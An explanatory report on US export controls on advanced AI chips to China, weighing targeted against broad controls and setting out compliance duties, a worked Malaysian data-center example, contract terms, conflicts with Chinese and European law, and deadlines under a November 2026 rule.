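Chip shortages are still holding back Chinese AI developers, according to *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies in spring 2026. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

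The shortage is mainly one of chips. China's data centers have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, over two fifths of the 56 gigawatts in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. China is much further behind in AI computing. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

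The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Those signs don't by themselves prove smuggling, because a developer could have rented the chips lawfully.

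The delay in sending data to distant chips probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks the delay probably does prevent this. Laws that restrict sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the best American ones, although the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training. Leading developers increased the computation in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year in the first half of the 2020s. At that pace, a 16-fold gap would take almost two years to close. Chinese developers therefore make up much of their disadvantage in other ways, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a model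 on a stronger model's answers.

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to computing power is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and on getting people to use AI. He also attributed this focus to Beijing's own priorities, so export controls are only part of the explanation.

Two countries whose best models are only months apart can also differ greatly in how much they can do with them. A developer with few chips may match last spring's American model and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, at the center of the policy debate. If that process depends heavily on running many AI systems at once, the difference in computing power will matter more than a 6.5-month lag suggests.

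### The argument for targeted controls

Supporters of targeted controls want BIS to restrict particular customers and uses and leave other trade alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most exports are harmless.
2. BIS can identify the harmful ones.
3. Enforcement can reach them.
4. Broad controls cost too much in sales and in relations with allies.

The numbers support the premise that most exports are harmless. Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's for rented ones add up to 1.7 million H100e, about 8 percent of the world total. The United States has about half of the world's data center capacity. If it also has half of the chips, smuggled and rented chips make up about a sixth of those elsewhere. Many of the smuggled and rented chips are used for harmless tasks such as recommending videos. The premise is much weaker in Southeast Asia, where the Carnegie Endowment expects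 much of the new capacity to serve Chinese customers.

The estimates cast doubt on the premise that BIS can identify harmful exports. King's range for one part of the rental market runs from 670,000 to 9 million, so the government clearly doesn't know who is using the chips. BIS could start with the few very large buyers that account for most of the known smuggling. But large schemes are also the easiest to discover, so the known cases may overstate large buyers' share of all smuggling.

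Whether enforcement can stop harmful exports depends on who is breaking the rules. Companies with a business to protect react quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smugglers brought into China tripled from 2024 to 2025.

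Black-market prices are a more hopeful sign. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack of B300s rose sharply, to $2.8 million in November 2026. Tighter enforcement would raise prices, but so would growing demand, so the rise alone doesn't show that smuggling fell.

The harm from broad controls depends on which ones BIS chooses. A total ban on sales to China would cost Nvidia fairly little now. Mills reports that China provided 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2026, and the company has had no trouble selling its chips elsewhere. Worldwide licensing would affect far more customers and anger allies, as the reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule showed. No one has convincingly estimated that damage.

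Patel and colleagues make a different case for leaving rentals alone, arguing that American companies earn the profits and that the United States can watch Chinese developers and cut them off at any time. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left rentals unregulated for similar reasons. The United States can cut customers off, but its ability to watch them is doubtful when American cloud companies won't disclose how much they rent to China. Patel and colleagues also prefer worldwide rules like the AI Diffusion Rule to a ban on remote access, so it is possible to oppose limits on rentals without supporting targeted controls.

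### The argument for broad controls

Supporters of broad controls want to require export licenses for whole countries, or for the whole world, and to allow few or no sales to China. They argue that a lack of computing power limits Chinese AI and that Chinese chipmakers can't replace the chips the controls block. They also argue that targeted rules let restricted companies get too much computing power, and that broad rules would let them get less.

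There is good evidence that computing power limits Chinese AI, mainly the trouble and expense companies take on to get more of it. The limit slows Chinese developers, but the 6.5-month lag shows that it is looser than one would expect from the raw numbers and hasn't kept them far from the frontier.

Over the next few years, the claim about Chinese chipmakers is the strongest part of the argument. If Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, it can't quickly replace smuggled and rented chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. But export controls protect Huawei's home market, and its growing share there should help it fund better chips.

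Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's computing power, but most rentals were legal until November 2026. Those rentals show that the old rules were too narrow, and the new rule hasn't been in force long enough for anyone to judge it. The claim that companies evade targeted rules too often is therefore less convincing than it looks.

Broad rules might let restricted companies obtain less computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped each country at about 49,900 H200s. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 through November 2025, and no unapproved company could have bought on that scale in one country under the cap. The rule would also have given BIS a record of most large buyers.

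Broad rules would do less about the other known routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to Chinese universities, which were already off limits. Smugglers who buy from American dealers would still lie on export papers. A total ban also makes smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 restrictions on the H20 were one reason smuggling grew that year.

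The evidence for broad controls is stronger for particular places than for the whole world. Licensing is easy to justify in Malaysia, where one trade route may have carried 180,000 H100e to China, but much harder to justify in Switzerland. BIS's current mix of country lists and customer tests fits this evidence better than broad or targeted controls alone, as long as BIS can update the lists as fast as smugglers change routes.

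### Evidence that would separate them

The November 2026 rule creates a natural experiment, because sellers now generally need a license for Malaysia and the four other listed countries but not for the Philippines. If China's unexplained server imports from Malaysia fall and no similar imports appear from elsewhere, requiring licenses for a short list of countries is enough. If the same trade moves to the Philippines within a few months, the case for worldwide licensing will be much stronger.

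License applications will help show whether BIS can identify customers. If existing data centers' applications and canceled contracts together account for about 1 million H100 equivalents by the February 2027 deadline, ChinaTalk's estimate was about right and operators know who their customers are. If they account for only 100,000, either the estimate was far too high or most of the customers are hidden. BIS could tell which by comparing the applications with Nvidia's sales records and the data centers' electricity use.

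BIS could also measure detection instead of guessing at it, by inspecting large buyers chosen at random. Its officers now visit buyers they already suspect, so their results can't show how common diversion is. If they inspected 200 random buyers and found that 2 no longer had their chips, targeted enforcement would look manageable, but if they found 40, BIS could hardly deal with diversion one customer at a time.

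The effect on Chinese models will take longer to see. If rented capacity shrinks and their lag behind American models grows from 6.5 months to a year or more, controls on computing power are working, whichever kind is responsible. If the lag stays the same after Chinese developers lose several hundred thousand H100e, the case for accepting the downsides of broad controls becomes much weaker. Analysts would also have to check how much Chinese developers were learning from American models through distillation, which chip controls don't prevent.

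## What companies building across borders have to do

Companies have to follow these rules even though no one yet knows how well they work. A single data center in Malaysia may involve a server maker in Taiwan, an owner in Europe, tenants from several countries and a bank in Singapore, each with different duties under US law. The outline below explains those duties but is not legal advice. A company with a specific transaction should consult a lawyer or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a written opinion.

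| Role | What to check first | What to record or report | When to get a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | The chip, the destination, the buyer's parent and owners, and a data center's planned customers | The results of these checks; sales under the exemption for US companies | Before shipping |
| Data center operator | Each customer's headquarters, ultimate parent and owners | Computing power supplied to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Before supplying them with more than 12 million TPP |
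| AI developer renting abroad | Whether its own customers or partners are such companies | Who uses the rented chips | Usually not for renting, but sometimes for software or technology it sends abroad |
| Chip designer using a foreign foundry | Its own location, its parent's headquarters and its status with BIS | The design details the foundry needs | The foundry applies before it ships |
| Lender or investor | Whether the borrower has the licenses it needs | The evidence behind the decision to lend | Not for the loan itself |

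The EAR require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years.

### Sellers and chip designers

For a data center order, the seller now has to consider the buyer's customers as well as the buyer. It should ask for a list of planned tenants, with each tenant's headquarters and the number of chips it will use. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects sellers to check for ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A seller that keeps the list can later show what it knew when it shipped.

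Some sellers have stopped shipping. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia has had the makers of its AI servers stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. A general halt is understandable in the first weeks, but it also hurts buyers that would get a license or don't need one.

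A chip designer has to either give the foundry enough information to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled, or become an approved designer. It doesn't usually apply for the license itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline for approval applications to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized designers for 180 days. If a designer misses the deadline, its foundry may refuse to ship its chips.

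Foundries are now presumed to need a license for chips made with advanced processes when the chips' designers are in China, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule narrows the ways to overcome this presumption but does not remove them all. Garcia Herrero's statement that foundries need a license for chips from designers in these countries is therefore too broad.

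### Operators, developers and lenders

A seller can do most of its checking before shipment, but an operator has to keep checking for as long as it rents out chips, because a customer can be bought by a Chinese company, sublet its capacity or ask for more. The operator therefore needs a running total of the computing power it supplies to restricted companies, and someone with the authority to refuse a contract that would push the total over the limit.

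An AI developer rarely needs a license to rent chips abroad. But the customer, not the cloud company, is the exporter of anything the customer moves onto a rented server. An American developer that uploads controlled software or technical data to a server in Malaysia, for example, must check whether the upload needs a license. This check is simpler for model weights now that BIS has repealed its separate control on them. A developer that plans to let a Chinese company use some of the chips should also tell the operator, because that use counts toward the operator's total.

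Banks don't need an export license to make a loan, but General Prohibition Ten bars them from financing chips they know were exported illegally, just as it bars companies from using those chips. Most lenders probably worry more about being repaid, since a borrower that can't get chips can't earn rent from them. In AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, says that lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows them a US license.

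Before the November rule took effect, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added export-control terms to a proposed loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). The terms would let the banks declare a default if Bridge broke export-control rules. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said at the time that their firms had not changed their terms. By early December, lenders including ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank were asking another borrower whether it could legally bring its chips into Indonesia.

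American investors must also follow Treasury Department rules, in force since January 2025, that prohibit certain investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and require reports on some others.

### 2,000 B200s in Malaysia

Suppose a European-owned data center in Malaysia orders 2,000 B200s from a server maker in Taiwan. The operator plans to rent 400 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company and 1,600 to an American AI developer.

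The server maker needs a license for all 2,000 chips because they are going to Malaysia and the operator isn't American. Having an American tenant probably doesn't help. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", and a developer that uses chips over a network never receives them. The developer would have a much better claim to the exemption if it bought its 1,600 chips itself and paid the operator to house them.

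The server maker also needs a license because of the Chinese tenant. The subsidiary's location in Singapore makes no difference, since its parent is headquartered in China. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, 400 B200s supply 14.4 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million.

This second requirement probably applies to the whole order as well. BIS controls chips destined for a data center that will supply significant computing power to restricted companies, not only the chips those companies will use. On a literal reading, one Chinese tenant with a fifth of the chips brings the American developer's 1,600 under the rule too, even if the developer buys them itself. BIS could still approve them, since it reviews these applications case by case.

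The server maker should be able to cover both requirements with one application that describes the whole plan. If the Chinese company effectively ordered the 400 chips, BIS might also argue that the sale was "for" that company. The seller would then face the headquarters test and its presumption of denial.

If BIS approves the purchase and the planned rentals, the operator doesn't need another license when the rentals begin, provided it follows the conditions. If the application mentioned only the American developer, the operator needs its own license before it gives the Chinese subsidiary access above the threshold.

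### Counting the rented chips

The operator counts only the 400 chips, out of 2,000. It should count them even when they are idle, because Morrison Foerster describes the control as depending on how much computing power the customer can access. A contract for 300 chips with an option to use 100 more at busy times therefore counts as 400.

| Arrangement | TPP supplied to Chinese companies | Above the threshold? |
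|---|---|---|
| 400 B200s at one site | 14,400,000 | Yes |
| 333 at one site | 11,988,000 | No |
| 333, plus 10 that the American developer sublets to a Chinese start-up | 12,348,000 | Yes |
| 200 at each of two linked sites | 14,400,000 combined | Yes |
| 200 at each of two independent sites | 7,200,000 per site | No |

The exact model matters this close to the limit. The version of the B200 in Nvidia's GB200 systems is faster, with a TPP of about 40,000, so only 300 of those would fit. An operator should get the TPP in writing from the manufacturer and stay somewhat below the limit.

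Putting the Chinese tenant's 400 chips in a locked room with their own network helps the operator prove that the tenant can't use idle chips from the other 1,600, but it doesn't reduce the total. Moving 200 of the tenant's chips to a second site would help only if the two sites were independent, with no shared workloads or copied data. Even then, the EAR prohibit transactions intended to evade the rules, so an operator that splits one customer's training job between two buildings just to avoid a license is taking a serious risk.

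The simplest solution is to rent the Chinese subsidiary 67 fewer chips, about 3 percent of the site's total. The American developer might take them instead. The data center rule would then no longer apply to the order. The server maker would still need the license for Malaysia and should tell BIS about the Chinese tenant, and BIS could refuse the license or set conditions.

### If the service already existed

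Now suppose the operator bought the chips in 2025 and was already renting 400 to the Chinese subsidiary before November 19, 2026. To keep renting it all 400, the operator has to obtain a license by February 17, 2027. Otherwise it has to reduce the subsidiary's share to 333 chips or fewer, or end the service.

The operator should prepare to reduce the tenant's chips even if it expects approval. If it applies on December 15 and the agencies take the full 90 days, it won't have an answer until March 15, almost four weeks after the deadline. It could make the reduction in February and restore the other 67 chips if BIS approves.

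The operator also shouldn't give the subsidiary more chips in the meantime. The 90 days are for operators that want to continue existing services, so adding 50 chips in January would probably require a license first. If the subsidiary uses the chips only to recommend videos or products, the operator may not need a license, but it should get a written description of the work and check it against how the chips are used.

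An operator also has to ask how the chips reached Malaysia. A license for future service wouldn't legalize an unlawful sale made in 2025. The relief that BIS gave bona fide operators in May 2026 may let the operator keep running its chips.

### What to put in the contract

Most of an operator's duties depend on facts that only its customers know. Purush expects operators to ask customers to identify who will use the computing power, report changes in ownership or use, and help with license applications. A contract for the Malaysian data center might include these terms:

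| Subject | Contract term | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer names its ultimate parent and its owners, and reports changes within a few days | Company registry extracts and dated statements |
| Capacity | The customer can't use more than a fixed number of chips | Hourly log of the chips assigned to each customer |
| Subletting | The customer needs consent and must get the same information from its own customers | List of subtenants and their chips |
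| Use | The customer describes its work and reports major changes | Statement of use, checked against job sizes |
| Audit | An independent auditor can examine accounts and access records | Login records and audit reports |
| Termination | The operator can suspend service if a license is refused or the customer gave false information | Notices and the time access ended |

Companies should build the cap on capacity into the software that assigns chips, so that a salesperson can't exceed it by mistake. A promise to stay below 333 chips is much less useful if the software will still assign more on request.

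The usage logs don't have to be large. An hourly record of who had each of the 2,000 chips would come to about 88 million entries over five years, which an ordinary laptop could handle.

Two earlier rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are useful guides to the records it expects. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) covers data centers that want advance approval, and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers sales to China. An operator that kept similar records would be well prepared for questions, though neither earlier rule is a checklist for the November rule.

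Termination is the hardest term to negotiate. According to Purush, an operator that loses a major tenant may still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and loan interest. The tenant will say it shouldn't pay for chips it can't use. A contract can divide the loss. For example, it can let the operator keep a deposit if the tenant hid a Chinese owner, but not if BIS refused a license for an honest application.

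### Delayed loans and canceled business

AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis count of $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled cloud business, the largest figure for the disruption so far. The count includes delayed deals that may still go ahead, so it is not a measure of losses.

Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though none had been canceled. According to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a bank withdrew from a $372 million loan to the data center company Digital Halo, and banks had more questions about $480 million for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company. A private credit fund also withdrew its support for a $300 million loan to a data center in Thailand.

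The Bridge loan accounts for about 85 percent of the $7.8 billion, so the problem is less broad than the total makes it look. Lenders already had reason to be careful with Bridge before the rule, because it had once sold computing power to Megaspeed.

Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, is better evidence of the rule's own effect. Zankore, which Nvidia and other companies are developing, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. AsiaOne reports that banks' efforts to share the loan with other lenders have since stalled, and that Zankore hasn't drawn any of the money. Its lenders are weighing the possibility that BIS will delay, deny or later withdraw a license.

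The effects extend beyond Southeast Asia. PaleBlueDot, a Californian cloud company, is seeking about $600 million for a South Korean site that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, and lenders have asked whether the company needs a license. Its American headquarters doesn't exempt it from the data center rule, but it may be able to use the exemption for recommender systems if the platform will run only those. Garcia Herrero adds that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland may be affected.

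But lenders haven't stopped financing data centers. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for them from January to December 2, 2026, which AsiaOne reports is 45 percent more than in 2025. Most of that money predates the rule, so the total for early 2027 will be a better measure of how lenders have responded to it. Large Chinese companies can also borrow at home. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan that is reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. That money can pay for buildings and power, but ByteDance's suppliers will still need licenses for American chips.

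Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to Chinese owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45 percent. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the four-country figure would be 63 percent. This wide range is a problem for lenders as well as researchers, because a bank that doesn't know a building's tenants can't tell whether the rent is at risk.

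### The burden on small companies

Because of the data center threshold, many small operators outside the five listed countries won't need a license under this rule. A Japanese company with a single site and 300 B200s can't exceed 12 million TPP, whoever its customers are. It still has to check those customers, but it will need a license only if it expands or links its site to others.

Small buyers in the five countries have no such protection. A university in Kuala Lumpur that wants one server with eight B200s needs its supplier to get a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS repealed as too burdensome, the university could have bought nearly 750 B200s a year without a license. BIS could restore an exemption for small orders, though smugglers might then divide large orders among many small buyers.

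BIS has usually estimated in its rules that filling in a license application takes about half an hour. That estimate leaves out most of the work, such as tracing the customer's owners, collecting documents from tenants and answering officials' questions. Google can spread the cost of a compliance department over hundreds of thousands of chips, but a Malaysian start-up with 200 chips has to do much of the same work. Unlike an American competitor, the start-up also has to wait for a license.

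### Conflicts with Chinese law

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

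The Chinese tenant in the Malaysian example could therefore need permission from both the US and China. BIS controls the chips in Malaysia, and China may control the model the tenant wants to copy onto them. If either government refuses, the chips sit idle. The operator should make the tenant responsible for any Chinese approval and agree in advance who pays while approvals are pending. The tenant may also hesitate to describe its model in a US license application, because a detailed technical description could be controlled technology.

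China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 creates a more direct conflict. It prohibits organizations and individuals from carrying out or helping carry out foreign governments' discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organizations. A Chinese company can sue in a Chinese court for its losses. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measures might be violating the law.

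An operator that cuts off a Chinese tenant because BIS refused a license comes very close to the conduct the Chinese law describes. The operator's exposure depends on what it has in China. A company with one building in Johor has little for a Chinese court to seize, but a European cloud company with an office in Shanghai has staff and assets at risk. BIS doesn't accept compliance with Chinese law as an excuse for breaking the EAR.

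Careful wording can reduce the risk. A contract that requires every tenant to disclose its owners and lets the operator suspend anyone who lacks a required license looks less discriminatory than one that singles out Chinese companies. A Chinese court could still judge the contract by its effect rather than its wording, particularly if only Chinese tenants lost service.

### Privacy and ownership records

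The names, addresses and passport copies of a tenant's shareholders are personal data, though information about the company itself generally is not. If the data center's European parent checks tenants from its head office, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. A company following US rules has to rely on another legal ground, usually its legitimate interest in avoiding penalties, and shouldn't collect more than it needs. It can generally justify asking for a major shareholder's name, stake and country of residence, but a copy of every small investor's passport would be harder to justify.

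Public records have become less helpful. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners. Some Chinese company databases have also restricted foreign users' access since 2023.

Chinese data laws bar companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese parent company could cite these laws when it refuses to send its shareholder records for a US license application. It is not clear whether a licensing office counts as law enforcement, though BIS handles both licensing and enforcement. Whatever the reason for a refusal, a data center operator that can't find out who owns a tenant should treat the tenant as restricted or turn it away.

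### Rules in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

A US license doesn't replace a license from the country the servers are shipped from. Most of these countries' rules cover goods and technology that cross a border, so they matter more to sellers and chip designers than to an operator renting out machines it already has.

The EU requires authorization to export listed goods, as well as some unlisted goods if they are for weapons or military use. In September 2025 the European Commission proposed adding certain advanced computing chips and assemblies to the list. A company that ships servers from Frankfurt to a data center in Malaysia has to check these rules. If the servers go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, EU law doesn't generally apply just because the data center is European-owned.

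Japan also controls both listed goods and unlisted goods for use in weapons. A Japanese operator that sells its old servers to a Malaysian company may therefore need approval from Tokyo as well as Washington. South Korea controls transfers of "national core technologies", which include advanced chip manufacturing methods. A Korean foundry may therefore need government approval to share some process details with a chip designer abroad.

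Taiwan matters most for hardware because its companies make most advanced AI chips and assemble many of the servers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply them. The server maker in the Malaysian example should also check whether the servers need a Taiwanese export permit.

### Dates and open questions

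| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 19, 2026 | The 30-day relief for shipments already under way ends |
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status |
| January 10, 2027 | The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends unless BIS extends it |
| January 19, 2027 | Comments on the November rule close |
| February 17, 2027 | Operators need a license to continue existing services above the threshold |

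AIAIAI.FYI gives December 21 as the first date, probably because December 19 is a Saturday. A shipper should use December 19 unless BIS confirms December 21. Companies have good reason to collect exact ownership percentages now, because the 50 percent test would return with the Affiliates Rule on January 10. Garcia Herrero also thinks the future of the November rule depends on US-China talks before then.

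BIS could settle in its final rule whether a tenant is an "end user" of the chips it rents. If tenants are end users, the American developer might qualify for the exemption in Malaysia, but each new tenant there might count as a transfer that needs a license. If they aren't, the operator can change ordinary tenants freely, but having an American tenant doesn't help it buy chips. The second reading fits better with BIS's old opinions on cloud computing.

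BIS could also clarify whether one large Chinese tenant brings a whole order under the data center rule, and how closely two sites must work together to count as linked. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the way operators add up computing power key subjects for comment. Companies can comment on the federal regulations website under number BIS-2026-0628. BIS will publish each comment as submitted unless the company marks the confidential parts and supplies a public version.

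Commenting doesn't extend any deadline. An operator that is unsure whether its sites are linked should separate them or apply for a license now, because BIS may not answer the question before February 17.
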